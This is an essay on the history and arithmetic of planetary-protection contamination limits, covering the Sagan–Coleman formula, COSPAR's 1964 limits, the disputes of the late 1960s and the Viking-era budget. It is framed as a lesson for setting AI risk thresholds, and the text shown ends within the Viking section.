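# Numerical contamination limits in planetary protection, and what they show about setting risk thresholds for AI

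## Why space agencies set limits on events nobody has observed

Planetary protection, usually called "planetary quarantine" in the 1960s and 1970s, is the practice of keeping spacecraft from carrying living things between Earth and other worlds. Forward contamination is the arrival of Earth organisms on another world. Back contamination is the release on Earth of material from another world, possibly with life in it. Since 1964 the rules have included numerical limits, such as one chance in ten thousand or one in a million, on events that nobody has ever observed. People who write safety rules for artificial intelligence face a similar difficulty, since some of the harms they most want to prevent have no precedent either. Some of them have proposed similar limits, called risk thresholds, on the probability of a given harm.

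Concern about spacecraft contaminating other worlds dates from the start of spaceflight. On 6 November 1957, a month after the launch of Sputnik, the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg was at a dinner in Calcutta where some guests hoped that the Soviet Union would mark the anniversary of its revolution with another launch, perhaps at the Moon. NASA's official history, *On Mars*, dates his concern that politics would outweigh science in the space programme to that evening. Back home, he circulated a memorandum on contamination. In 1958 the US National Academy of Sciences warned that badly sterilised spacecraft might "compromise and make impossible forever after critical scientific experiments".

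### What each kind of contamination threatens

Forward contamination mainly threatens the search for life. *Towards the Development of a National Planetary Protection Policy* (Locke, Cavanaugh and colleagues, 2019), a study for the White House, describes two ways this could happen. Microbes from Earth, or their remains, could cause an instrument on Mars to give a false positive for native life. Or Earth organisms could kill native ones, or change their surroundings, before anyone had studied them. Either outcome would be hard to undo because microbes reproduce. Unlike a smear of grease, a bacterium that found water and food could spread, and no later mission could clean it up.

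Space agencies follow the planetary protection policy of COSPAR, the Committee on Space Research, an international scientific body. COSPAR's stated aim for other worlds is to keep exploration from compromising the study of how life, and the chemistry that precedes it, began. This is narrower than protecting Mars for its own sake, and some of the people whom Locke and colleagues interviewed thought it too narrow. Others thought even this much protection excessive.

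Locke and colleagues judge the probability that back contamination would harm Earth's biosphere to be very low, but not low enough to dismiss. COSPAR's current policy, published in January, ranks the safety of Earth as the highest priority of planetary protection in Mars exploration (COSPAR, 2026). Agencies also restricted lunar samples, but dropped the restrictions after scientists studied the material that missions brought back and concluded that it posed no threat to health or the environment. Scientists cannot yet do the same for Mars because no spacecraft has brought back a sample.

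### From a treaty clause to an engineering requirement

The legal basis for contamination limits is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which 114 nations had ratified by April 2025 according to COSPAR (2025). Article IX requires states to explore other worlds without causing "their harmful contamination" and to avoid adverse changes to Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter, adopting "appropriate measures" where necessary. States must also consult one another before an activity that could cause harmful interference with other countries' work in space. Article VI makes each state responsible for its private companies as well as its own agencies.

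The treaty sets no numerical limit and does not define "harmful contamination". NASA (2024), in its handbook for planetary protection practitioners, counts the lack of a definition as a strength, because the term's meaning can change as knowledge grows. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) found that states had never had a serious dispute over the term. The same review gives reasons why this may change: few countries had flown missions that raised the problem, the United States had led throughout, and no private company had yet gone to Mars.

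The word "harmful" is too vague for engineers to design to. The people who assemble spacecraft shed microbes, and some of those microbes survive cleaning, so the only way to eliminate the risk is not to launch. Cleaning also costs money. Locke and colleagues collected estimates for Mars missions that range from 3 to 14 percent of a project's budget, and they add that the true cost may be unknowable. Someone therefore has to decide how clean a spacecraft must be, and a numerical limit is one way to record that decision so that engineers can design to it and reviewers can check it.

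COSPAR supplies most of these numbers. Its Panel on Planetary Protection reviews the science and recommends changes, which its Bureau then approves. The panel endorsed the current policy on 6 October 2025, and the Bureau approved it a month later. By its own terms, the policy is voluntary and not legally binding. A UN committee noted in 2017 that the policy serves as a reference standard for complying with Article IX, but did not make it law.

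Agencies make COSPAR's policy binding. NASA draws on it for a set of procedural requirements and a technical standard, which it applies to its own missions and to those it flies with partners. It also requires foreign agencies that use NASA equipment to follow COSPAR's guidance. The National Academies, however, trace practically all of COSPAR's substantive guidelines to NASA science and policy. NASA adopted rules for the Moon, Mars and Venus in 1963, and COSPAR followed in 1964. An international limit may therefore have begun as one agency's limit, so its adoption by COSPAR is weaker evidence of independent agreement than it looks. For private missions, Locke and colleagues found in 2019 that NASA had no legal mandate to make American companies follow its policy, and that no other US agency was clearly responsible for doing so.

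COSPAR sorts missions into five categories by where they go and what they do there. The requirements are lightest for missions to worlds of no direct interest to the study of life's origins, and much heavier for Mars landers. The fifth category covers missions that bring samples back.

### Counting microbes, and for how long it matters

Bioburden is the number of living microorganisms on or in a spacecraft. Nobody can count them all, so agencies usually count spores. A spore is a dormant form that some bacteria take in harsh conditions, and it withstands heat, drying, radiation and many disinfectants. NASA estimates that spores can stay dormant for tens of thousands of years. Planners of the Viking missions, which landed on Mars in 1976, chose spores as their measure of bioburden because spores were the organisms most likely to survive both the heat treatment of the spacecraft and the trip.

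To count spores, a technician wipes a measured area of the spacecraft with a damp swab or cloth, washes the microbes off it, and heats the liquid to 80°C for 15 minutes, which kills most cells that are not spores. The technician then puts the liquid on a nutrient jelly, keeps it at 32°C for 72 hours, and counts the colonies. COSPAR defines "spores" on a Mars mission as whatever survives this treatment and grows in this dish, so the count misses organisms that need other food or cannot live in oxygen. The count is a stand-in for the bioburden, but it is measured on real hardware, unlike most of the quantities in this field.

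A limit on contamination also needs a length of time, called the period of biological exploration, during which a world is to stay uncontaminated so that scientists can search for life there. For Mars, one COSPAR clause defines this period as 50 years from launch, and another lets planners assume at least 50 years from arrival. For icy worlds such as Jupiter's moon Europa, the period is 1,000 years from the start of this century.

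If each launch to Mars starts a new 50-year period, the end date keeps moving later. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, took a different view in a directive that Cowing (2026) reproduced in *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*. He says COSPAR introduced the period because it believed human expeditions would soon follow the first robots. They did not, and he describes the agencies as now working at the end of the original 50 years. Whether each launch restarts the period is therefore a policy choice that biology alone does not decide.

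The same limit is stricter when it covers a longer period. Suppose the chance that a piece of hardware contaminates a world must be at most one in ten thousand, and the risk is the same every year. If the limit covers 50 years, it allows a chance of about one in 500,000 per year, compared with one in ten million per year if it covers 1,000 years.

### Probabilities without a record

The rules express these limits as powers of ten. A limit of 10⁻⁴ is 1 divided by 10 four times, which is 0.0001, or one chance in ten thousand. Similarly, 10⁻³ is one in a thousand, and 10⁻⁶ is one in a million, a hundred times smaller than 10⁻⁴. Official documents often write 10⁻⁴ as 1 × 10⁻⁴.

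Regulators can estimate some risks by counting past accidents. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and investigators record the crashes. If 20 out of 40 million flights crashed (these figures are invented), the crash rate would be one in two million. A regulator could compare that rate with a limit, then use the next year's count to see whether the rate was rising or falling.

Space agencies cannot base contamination limits on past cases, because nobody has found Earth organisms growing on another planet, and nobody has found a Martian organism. The absence of cases doesn't prove much either, because the record is short. When an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence only that its probability is below roughly 3/*n*. A hundred missions without contamination would thus rule out a probability above about 3 percent per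 mission. Supporting a limit of one in ten thousand by experience alone would take some 30,000 missions without contamination. Somebody would also have to go back and check after each one, because a colony of bacteria under a Martian rock, unlike an airliner crash, could go unnoticed for centuries.

The remaining option is subjective probability, which states a person's degree of belief rather than a measured frequency. One way to define it is through a choice between bets. If a biologist is equally willing to bet that a given organism can grow on Mars or that she will draw the single red ball from an urn of a hundred, for the same prize, her probability for growth is one in a hundred. Another biologist with the same data may say one in ten thousand without either having made a mistake in arithmetic. Subjective probabilities are not arbitrary, since they have to be consistent with one another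 and change with the evidence. Weather forecasters give them daily and can check them against hundreds of outcomes, but planetary protection has no such record for scoring its experts.

Engineers rarely ask anyone for the final figure in one piece. In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) they estimate the chance of a bad outcome from the chances of the events that lead to it. Take an orbiter that is not supposed to land on Mars, with invented values for four steps:

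- the orbiter hits Mars by accident: 1 in 100;
- at least one organism aboard survives the crash: 1 in 10;
- a survivor ends up somewhere warm and wet enough for growth: 1 in 100;
- it multiplies and spreads there: 1 in 10.

The probability of the whole chain is the product:

10⁻² × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻² × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is the chance of that step *given that the earlier steps have happened*. A crash that drives debris deep into ice may kill more microbes than a gentle one but leave the survivors somewhere more habitable, so an analyst who averages each step separately can get the wrong product.

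The four factors also rest on very different evidence. Navigators can calculate the first from orbits and the failure records of earlier spacecraft, and laboratory tests provide some evidence for the second. Estimates of the third depend on patchy knowledge of Mars, and nobody has measured the fourth. An expert who put the fourth at one in ten thousand would get one in a billion for the whole chain, a thousandth of the earlier figure. A PRA would show that the disagreement came from this step, but not which figure was right.

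COSPAR asks for a "conservative estimate" of the poorly known quantities in missions to icy worlds, meaning one that leans towards overstating the risk. This is sensible, but multiplying deliberately pessimistic guesses produces a probability that no longer reflects what anyone actually believes. Two teams can also get very different results merely because one was pessimistic at more of the steps.

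### Limits on different events

A limit can attach to any link in such a chain. COSPAR's present policy has limits on several:

| Event | Limit | Period |
|---|---|---|
| A planetary body becomes contaminated | 1 in 1,000 | The period of biological exploration |
| Any part of an orbiter or flyby craft hits Mars | 1 in 100, then 1 in 20 | The first 20 years after launch, then years 20 to 50 |
| Any part of the launch rocket hits Mars | 1 in 10,000 | 50 years after launch |
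| An orbiter or flyby craft introduces a living Earth organism into a part of an icy world warmer than −28°C | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 years |

These limits can't be ranked by size alone, because they apply to different events. The orbiter's limit of 1 in 100 is for a crash, which is only the first step towards contamination, while the limit of 1 in 1,000 is for contamination itself. With the invented figures above, an orbiter that just met its limit would contaminate Mars with a probability of one in a million. A project may also avoid the impact limit by cleaning the orbiter to the standard for landers. The limit of one in a million for samples from Mars applies to the escape of a particle on Earth, whether or not the particle contains anything alive. Some limits apply to a single mission, while others apply to all missions to a planet.

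The same one-in-ten-thousand limit has been described as applying to different events. The National Academies describe the 1964 COSPAR framework, where the limit originated, as restricting the chance that a spacecraft would carry living organisms to a planet or hit one by accident. In the directive that Cowing reproduced, Isaacman describes the limit as a cap on the chance of exposing a world to Earth life that could survive and multiply there. An organism that arrives alive aboard a lander meets the first description, but to meet the second it must also be able to grow. The chance of growth was the factor scientists knew least about in the 1960s, and it still is.

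## The 1964 limit: how Sagan and Coleman's formula produced one in ten thousand

COSPAR adopted its first numerical limits in 1964, at its assembly in Florence. The chance that a spacecraft meant to land on another planet carried even one living organism had to be below one in ten thousand. The chance that an unsterilised flyby or orbiter hit the planet by accident could be no more than three in 100,000. Both figures came from a formula by Carl Sagan, then an astronomer at Harvard, and the Harvard physicist Sidney Coleman. The Florence meeting used the formula a year before their article appeared in *Astronautics and Aeronautics* in May 1965. *Decontamination standards for Martian exploration programs* (Coleman and Sagan, 1966) revised the formula slightly.

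A simpler form of the Sagan–Coleman formula is still in use. *Coleman-Sagan Equation* (Conley, 2022) describes how an analyst often starts with the number of microorganisms on the spacecraft and multiplies it by a series of factors to get the probability of contamination (Pc). Sagan and Coleman instead fixed the probability they would accept and solved for the number of organisms.

### From a research goal to a limit for each lander

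Their goal was a programme of 1,200 successful experiments on Mars, with a 0.999 chance that the planet would still be uncontaminated when the last one finished. That left a chance of 0.001, or one in a thousand, that Earth organisms would establish themselves first. The formula needs the following quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that Mars is still uncontaminated when the experiments are complete | 0.999 |
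| N | Number of successful experiments | 1,200 |
| E | Average number of experiments on each lander | 20 |
| Pe × Pl | Probability that an experiment works as designed, times the probability that conditions on Mars (such as the kind of life there) suit the design | about 0.1 |
| Pt | Probability that a lander works once it is on the surface | about 0.9 |
| Pg | Probability of growth: that one organism released on Mars survives, multiplies and spreads | about 0.01 |
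| n | Number of flybys and orbiters | 30 |
| σ | Average number of living organisms that one lander releases on Mars | unknown |
| Pi | Probability that one flyby or orbiter hits Mars by accident | unknown |

An average landing yields 20 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8 successful experiments, so the number of landings, L, must be 1,200 ÷ 1.8, or about 667.

Each lander releases σ organisms on average, and each organism has a chance Pg of contaminating Mars. When σPg is small, the chance that one lander contaminates Mars is about σPg, and the chance that it does not is about 1 − σPg. For a flyby or orbiter, the chance of leaving Mars clean is 1 − Pi, where Pi is the chance that the craft hits the planet. This term omits Pg because the formula counts any hit by an unsterilised craft as contamination, which is reasonable if the craft carries many thousands of organisms and each has a one-in-a-hundred chance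 of spreading.

Mars stays clean only if every lander, flyby and orbiter leaves it clean. If the missions are independent of one another, the chances multiply:

p = (1 − σPg)^L × (1 − Pi)^n

Natural logarithms turn the product into a sum, and for a small number x, ln(1 − x) is almost exactly −x. The equation becomes:

ln(1/p) ≈ LσPg + nPi

For p = 0.999 the left-hand side is 0.0010005, practically the same as the 0.001 that the programme can afford. Sagan and Coleman gave half of it to the landers and half to the flybys and orbiters, which makes each term on the right 0.0005. Then:

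σ = 0.0005 ÷ (667 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000075

Pi = 0.0005 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.000017

Landers may therefore release 0.75 organisms per 10,000 landings, and a flyby or orbiter may have about a 2 in 100,000 chance of hitting Mars.

Some of the inputs, such as Pg and the success rates, are estimates of fact, while others are choices. Nothing about Mars makes 0.999 the right value for p, and Sagan later described it as a measure of commitment to the goal. The equal split of the 0.001 is also a choice, and probably not the cheapest one, since sterilising a lander costs far more than steering an orbiter clear of the planet. Allotting nine tenths of the 0.001 to the landers would have allowed each to release 1.8 times as many organisms, but the limit on accidental impacts would have been five times as strict.

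The value of σ depends most on Pg. If a biologist put Pg at one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the same equation would give 0.75 organisms per lander, so three landers in four could each release a living microbe without breaking the limit.

### A slip with logarithms, and 667 landings

Sagan and Coleman printed higher values, about 2 in 10,000 for σ and 4 in 100,000 for Pi. *A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards* attributes most of the difference to their use of base-10 logarithms where the formula calls for natural logarithms. The critique came out of the NASA contractor Exotech and expands on comments made to a NASA subcommittee in December 1965.

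The slip must have been slightly more complicated than that, because the base-10 logarithm of 1/0.999 is about 0.00043, which would have made the limits stricter. The printed values instead fit a total of about 0.0023, which is 0.001 multiplied by 2.3, the factor for converting base-10 logarithms into natural ones. Someone seems to have applied the conversion to a number that did not need it. The printed limits were therefore about 2.3 times too lax. This error is small compared with the uncertainty in Pg, and COSPAR's own figure of 1 in 10,000 lies between the printed value and the corrected one.

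The number of landings is a more serious problem. If nine launches in ten end in a successful landing, 667 landings take about 740 launches. COSPAR's statement referred to a period of about ten years, so a lander would have had to leave for Mars more than once a week. The *Critique* calls this clearly unrealistic and adds that it is inconsistent with the figure of 30 flybys and orbiters. Every lander needs a carrier craft to bring it to Mars, and the carrier is not sterilised and can itself hit the planet. The number of landers should therefore be about equal to the number of flybys and orbiters.

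Sagan and Coleman seem to have expected far fewer than 667 landings. The National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection* quotes their article as envisaging 60 landers, 30 flybys and orbiters, and 1,200 experiments. Sixty landers with 20 experiments each would carry 1,200 experiments, but the formula requires 1,200 successful experiments, and at Sagan and Coleman's success rates 60 landings would produce only 108. Using 60 landings in the equation instead of 667 raises σ to about 8 in 10,000, eleven times the corrected value.

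The *Critique* also works backwards from COSPAR's limit of one in ten thousand and finds that it implies 555 lander launches. With a more plausible 30 landers and 30 other craft, the limit would be about 2 in 1,000 for an organism aboard a lander and about 2 in 100,000 for accidental impact. On those assumptions, COSPAR's limits were about seventeen times too strict for landers and slightly too lenient for orbiters. Together they would have allowed a total risk close to the intended 0.001, but allotted about 97 percent of it to craft that were never meant to land.

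### How the Florence group reached its two limits

The study group that proposed the limits met during COSPAR's May 1964 symposium. Carl-Göran Hedén, a bacteriologist at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, convened it, and Sagan was its rapporteur. The other members included the astronomer Audouin Dollfus, the biochemist Marcel Florkin and Lawrence Hall of NASA.

Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967) recall in *Contamination of Mars* that each member present gave a best estimate for every quantity in the formula. The group then calculated the resulting values of σ and, after further rounds of discussion, reached a final value of one in ten thousand. The Soviet microbiologist A. A. Imshenetskii was ill and missed the meeting, so the group had no estimates from the Soviet Union, the only other country then sending spacecraft to Mars. Because members could revise their estimates between rounds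 after seeing the limit they produced, the final value is partly a judgement about which limit seemed reasonable.

The group based its limits partly on what was achievable. Its report, in COSPAR's *Contamination of the Moon and Planets*, calls the scientific case for sterility "absolute", but bases the degree of sterilisation on the risks that members would accept "so planetary exploration will not be impossibly difficult". The group also thought that engineers could meet both limits with known methods.

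The report describes the group's inputs as conservative, whereas Sagan and his co-authors later described them as best estimates. If they were best estimates, the group believed that a programme that just met the limits would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of contaminating Mars. If they were conservative, the group believed the real chance was lower, but did not estimate how much lower.

The group used a simple example to explain why such a small number was worth the trouble. If a single organism on Mars divided once every 30 days and none of its descendants died, after eight years, or fewer than a hundred doublings, there would be about as many of them as there are bacteria on Earth. The group offered this only as an illustration, because it ignores death and competition. But it shows why the limit applies to a single organism, since the size of the original load hardly matters if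 a microbe can grow at all.

The group applied the same standard to Venus, since nobody could yet rule out life in its clouds, and a less strict one to the Moon. It also held that the standard did not depend on how likely native life was, unless scientists could firmly exclude both native life and the growth of Earth organisms. This is hard to reconcile with a policy meant to protect the search for life, because there is less to lose by contaminating a planet that is less likely to have any. However, the group also wanted to protect the chemistry of a lifeless planet.

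COSPAR's Resolution 26 adopted both limits and extended the lander limit to craft that enter a planet's atmosphere. The consultative group above the study group had proposed stricter measures, in which the United Nations would declare Mars a "Temporary Biological Preserve" and launching nations would send only flyby missions there for the time being.

### One in ten thousand before Florence

The figure of one in ten thousand was probably in circulation in the United States before the Florence group met. In *JPL Spacecraft Sterilization Technology Program*, a status report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), Drummond and Magistrale (1965) cite a NASA requirement that the probability of landing a living organism on Mars be less than 1 in 10,000. Their source for the requirement is a paper that Hall and a colleague presented at the Florence meeting. For the reasoning behind the number,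 they refer to a JPL report by L. D. Jaffe from January 1963, sixteen months before the Florence meeting, and for a similar analysis to a conference paper published in 1960.

Hall was therefore both a member of the study group and a co-author of the paper that gave NASA's requirement, so it is less surprising that the group's estimates multiplied out to the same figure. The evidence is not conclusive, because JPL wrote its report after the Florence meeting and may have fitted an older argument to a newer number. But Jaffe's reasoning predates the meeting, so he cannot have taken it from there.

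The sterilisation method also predated the COSPAR limit. In 1963 NASA had accepted 24 hours at 135°C as enough to sterilise flight equipment, and JPL had been studying how that treatment affected hardware since about 1961. To qualify, an electronic part had to work after three 36-hour periods at 145°C. Engineers knew how hard this could be from the Ranger Moon probes, the first spacecraft with a sterilisation requirement. So many Ranger parts could not withstand the heat that the programme granted repeated waivers, and in late 1962 NASA dropped the strict requirement for lunar craft.

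### An organism aboard is not yet contamination

The 1964 limit for landers applied to the presence of one living organism aboard. For that organism to contaminate Mars, it would also have to get out of the spacecraft and then grow. COSPAR in effect assumed that any organism aboard would get out. With a Pg of one in a hundred, a lander that just met the limit had a chance of contaminating Mars of:

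1/10,000 × 1 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Reading the 1964 figure as a cap on contamination therefore makes it a hundred times laxer than it was. JPL's status report already mixed up the two readings in 1965. Its introduction applies NASA's one-in-ten-thousand requirement to landing a living organism on Mars, but the chapter on electronic parts, three pages later, applies it to "contaminating Mars with viable Earth organisms". Isaacman's 2026 account repeats the confusion by applying the limit to organisms able to survive and multiply.

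There was a practical reason for setting the limit at this point in the chain. Engineers control what is aboard a spacecraft, and they can calculate the effect of heating it. If a lander starts with N₀ organisms, the expected number alive after heating for a time t is:

N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

Here D is the time needed at a given temperature to kill nine tenths of the population. If a lander carries 100,000 spores, one is expected to survive after five such periods, and after nine the chance of any survivor is one in ten thousand. In *Relationship of Planetary Quarantine to Biological Search Strategy*, Levinthal, Lederberg and Sagan (1968) defended the COSPAR limit partly by arguing that the result of a final heat treatment could be calculated within a narrow range, unlike the biology of Mars.

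The calculation still assumes that heat keeps killing spores at the same rate when too few are left to count, which nobody could test directly. Experimenters can count survivors until about one is left. *A Rational Model for Spacecraft Sterilization Requirements* (Brannen, 1967) points out that the COSPAR limit then requires extrapolating through four more tenfold reductions. If a few spores are unusually resistant, or sit inside a part that warms slowly, the real chance of a survivor could be much higher than the calculated one.

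The *Critique* raises a different problem, that D and Pg are not independent. Laboratories measure D by checking which heated spores can still grow in a rich nutrient broth. Pg should therefore be the chance that a heat-damaged spore revives on Mars, where it must survive freezing, thawing and ultraviolet light and then find something as nourishing as the broth. The figure of one in a hundred may be far too high for such a spore, even if it is right for a healthy one.

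The same paper argues that the exact number matters less than its defenders and critics supposed. Its worst case is a lander made of 2,000 pounds of garden soil, with about two million spores in every gram. Assuming 30 landings and a Pg of one in a hundred, the paper calculates that heating for 15 periods of length D is enough to sterilise even this. Each further period divides the expected survivors by ten, so making the limit ten times stricter adds only one period, and correcting Sagan and Coleman's logarithms adds about a third of one. The *Critique* concludes that adopting any number without considering how engineers will implement it has little practical value, and that agencies should specify the heating itself.

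This argument works well for a lander that can withstand the heat. But if a project's batteries fail in the fourteenth heating period, the difference between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand can decide whether it flies on time, even though heating time grows only logarithmically as the limit tightens.

### The 1967 dispute over release and growth

In July 1965 the American probe Mariner 4 flew past Mars and found a very thin atmosphere. Horowitz, Sharp and Davies (1967), in *Planetary Contamination I*, argued that Mars was more hostile than people had supposed, so quarantine rules should be less strict. They thought organisms sealed inside solid parts would almost never get out, and any that did were unlikely to grow. On this view it was enough to sterilise a lander's surfaces.

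Norman Horowitz and his co-authors expected little of the erosion that could break open a lander. They cited a calculation that put the highest winds on Mars at 80 to 160 km/h, and estimated that sand would begin to move only at 145 to 250 km/h. Sagan and colleagues replied that both calculations were so uncertain that the two results were effectively the same, and that astronomers had often seen yellow clouds, probably of dust. They also listed other things that could break a lander apart, including about 14,000 cycles of heating and cooling over a few decades.

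Sagan and Coleman's more convincing argument was about crashes, and it did not depend on the weather on Mars. They put the chance of a crash landing at about one in ten, and thought a one-in-a-hundred chance of an impact at several kilometres per second was not obviously unreasonable for the missions then in preparation. At 6 km/s a spacecraft would shatter completely, and fragments could land a thousand kilometres away within minutes, before ultraviolet light had killed everything on them. Biological weapons had shown that microbes inside a shell or grenade can survive when it bursts.

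Sagan and his co-authors refused to treat a compound risk of about one in a hundred as zero when the stakes were very high. That is a fair objection to setting the probability of release at zero, but it does not justify the probability of 1 that the COSPAR limit implied. If one organism in a hundred gets out, the same formula allows a hundred times as many aboard, and the limit becomes one in a hundred. To justify keeping it at one in ten thousand, they needed to show either that release was nearly certain or that nobody could estimate its probability. They argued mainly that nobody could estimate it.

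The two sides disagreed about growth because they disagreed about liquid water. Horowitz and his co-authors regarded Mars as geologically inactive and too dry for Earth microbes. Sagan's side suggested that Mars might have hot springs, salty pools that freeze only well below 0°C, and films of water that form each morning as frost melts. They cited experiments in which microbes grew with only 15 minutes of liquid water a day. They also argued that mission planners look for life in the wettest and warmest places, so a lander is more likely to deliver microbes where they can grow than if its site were chosen at random. For these reasons they thought that a Pg of one in a hundred might be too low. A letter to *Science* that August, *Contamination of Planets* (1967), also focused on Pg.

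Neither side had evidence that could settle the value of Pg, so the burden of proof became important. Sagan and his co-authors wanted it to fall on "those advocating a relaxation of standards". They reasoned that if the commitment to a one-in-a-thousand total was uncertain by a factor of 100, the other quantities had to be known with about the same precision. They saw an uncertainty of a factor of 100 or more in each of Horowitz's objections.

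Such uncertainty is a good reason not to rely on Horowitz's low estimates, but it counts equally against the original derivation. If release and growth are each uncertain by a factor of 100, the resulting limit is uncertain by a factor of up to 10,000, and the formula can't show that one in ten thousand is a better starting point than one in a hundred. A rule that puts the burden of proof on one side then keeps whichever number came first in place. There can be good reasons for such a rule when mistakes are irreversible, but they support caution in general rather than any particular number.

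### If someone else has already contaminated the planet

Murray, Davies and Eckman gave a different reason for relaxing the rules in *Planetary Contamination II* (1967). They suspected that Soviet probes had already carried living microbes to Mars and Venus, and expected more to follow. American restrictions could not reduce the probability of contamination below the level Soviet missions had set. They proposed that the United States allow itself a specified fraction of the organisms that Soviet missions had delivered and would deliver. If the Soviet Union would not disclose how it sterilised its spacecraft, American engineers should have more freedom, including the use of gas instead of heat where necessary.

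Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg replied that if someone throws a lighted match into a dry forest, you are not free to throw in a handful of your own, because his match may go out. They also saw that the argument for relaxing the rules because of Soviet missions was hard to reconcile with Horowitz's, because if Earth microbes had almost no chance of growing on Mars, Soviet probes had not contaminated it either.

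Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose Soviet missions have contaminated Mars with a probability of one in ten, and an American programme adds a risk of one in a thousand. The American risk matters only if Mars is still clean, and the probability of that is nine in ten, so the programme's precautions keep 90 percent of their value. They become pointless only when contamination by others is nearly certain. The *Planetary Contamination II* argument is stronger against the one-in-a-thousand limit on the total for all nations, which the Soviet Union has already exceeded a hundredfold in this example. Such a limit gives no guidance once one nation has broken it, even though each further mission can still do harm.

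Sagan's group also hoped that visible American care would encourage the Soviet Union to be more careful. They suggested that giving Soviet engineers sterilisable batteries would serve science better than sending microbes to Mars. The other camp's proposal would have rewarded the less careful country by letting it influence everyone's standard.

### Weighing contamination against delay

Sagan and Coleman's formula has a term for contamination but none for the cost of preventing it. Levinthal and his two colleagues, who had answered Horowitz the year before, acknowledged in 1968 that the earlier studies contained little discussion of values. Those studies rested on the assumptions that the search for life outweighed everything else and that it might need as many as 60 missions. Levinthal and his colleagues wanted planners to use decision theory, which assigns a value and a probability to every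 outcome of every option and uses them to compare the options. They listed what such an analysis would have to include, even the possibility that people might one day want to make Mars habitable with specially bred plants, which stray microbes could outcompete. Until someone had done this analysis, they preferred to keep standards at least as strict as COSPAR's.

A year later, Steg and Cornell carried out a small version of this analysis in *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars*. They assumed that politicians would choose the date of the first human landing without regard to biology, and that human crews would bring microbes. Under those assumptions, a robotic mission lost to delay could never be made up, and whatever it could have revealed about an untouched Mars would be lost too.

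In Steg and Cornell's model, mission number k incurs a loss f(k) if it fails to return unbiased data and a loss g(k) if it contaminates Mars. A mission that does both incurs both losses, and once Mars is contaminated, all later data are biased. They valued the information from 30 missions at 100 points in total and assigned another 100 points to contaminating Mars itself. They kept Sagan and Coleman's assumptions that every organism aboard gets out and that one in a hundred contaminates the planet. They also assumed, pessimistically, that any contamination spreads before the next mission arrives.

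Even with perfectly sterile landers, the programme has an expected loss of 19 points, because a mission has a 19 percent chance of crashing or otherwise failing to return good data. How the 100 points of information are spread over the missions affects both how much contamination adds to this loss and whether removing it is worth a delay, so Steg and Cornell tried three patterns. The table compares launching now with waiting for the length of one mission to make the landers ten times cleaner. Lower figures are better.

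| Chance of an organism aboard if launched now | Later missions worth more: now / wait | All worth the same: now / wait | Earlier missions worth more: now / wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 23.6 / 19.6 | 23.2 / 22.1 | 22.6 / 39.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 19.5 / 19.2 | 19.4 / 21.7 | 19.4 / 39.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 19.0 / 19.2 | 19.0 / 21.7 | 19.0 / 39.3 |

At one in a thousand, launching now is better under all three patterns. When earlier missions are worth more, launching now is better even at one in ten, because the first mission provides a quarter of the information. Steg and Cornell considered this pattern the most realistic, since later missions build on what earlier ones find. They concluded that a limit of one in a hundred should be enough if all missions were worth the same, and perhaps one in ten if the early ones were worth more. They put the international limit at the time at one in a thousand,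 already ten times looser than the 1964 limit.

They also calculated how bad contamination would have to be to justify waiting. If all missions were worth the same, a one-mission delay that cut the risk from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand would be worthwhile only if contaminating Mars meant losing about 9,900 points, or 99 times the value of everything the 30 missions could discover. That multiple is about 6 if later missions are worth more, and about 750 if earlier ones are.

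Someone who defends the 1964 limit can accept these figures and still reject the conclusion. Thirty missions would teach us only a small part of what people might ever learn from Mars, and contamination could spoil the planet for every later generation of scientists or destroy the only other life within reach. When Steg and Cornell raised the loss from contamination from 100 points to 1,000, launching at once was best only if the lander was about ten times cleaner than it had to be at 100. Their choice of 100 points has no more evidence behind it than Sagan and Coleman's choice of 0.999, but it states how bad contamination would be, so a critic can dispute that judgment directly. The formula had left it implicit in a probability.

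## Viking: sharing out a one-in-a-thousand budget

The 1964 limits applied to one spacecraft at a time, but in 1969 COSPAR stated its limit as a total for each planet. For Mars and other planets that mattered to the search for life, the chance of contamination was to be no more than one in a thousand over a period of biological exploration "ending in 1988" (quoted in Tennen, 2002, *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy*). The National Academies describe this period as the twenty years from 1968. The total covered every mission by every country, so somebody had to divide it up. The two Viking spacecraft that NASA launched to Mars in 1975 each received a share.

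### When the total replaced the 1964 limits

People who worked with the total disagreed about when it was set. Hall, in *Planetary Quarantine*, attributes it to COSPAR's 1964 resolution, although he sat on the Florence study group that proposed that year's limits. Harrison and North (1973), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models*, date it to 1966. The National Academies' *Historical Origins of Planetary Protection Policies* (2017) gives 1967.

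The wording of COSPAR's 1964 resolution rules out Hall's date. The resolution limits living organisms aboard landers and accidental impacts by other craft, and one in a thousand appears only in the calculation behind those limits. The evidence for the later dates is thinner. *Estimation of Planetary Contamination Probabilities* (Schalkowsky, 1966) refers to a position on COSPAR's resolution that NASA submitted to a meeting in Vienna in May 1966, so a revision was probably under discussion by then. COSPAR most likely settled on a total in 1966 or 1967 and restated it with an end date in 1969.

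Steg and Cornell's paper does not fit this sequence neatly, because they took the international limit to be a one-in-a-thousand chance of a living organism aboard a lander. Neither the 1964 nor the 1969 wording contains such a limit. COSPAR may have briefly relaxed its lander limit tenfold, or Steg and Cornell may have applied the new number to the old event. If the probability of growth (Pg) is one in a hundred, a lander at the one-in-a-thousand limit has only a one-in-100,000 chance of contaminating Mars, a hundredth of the total for the planet.

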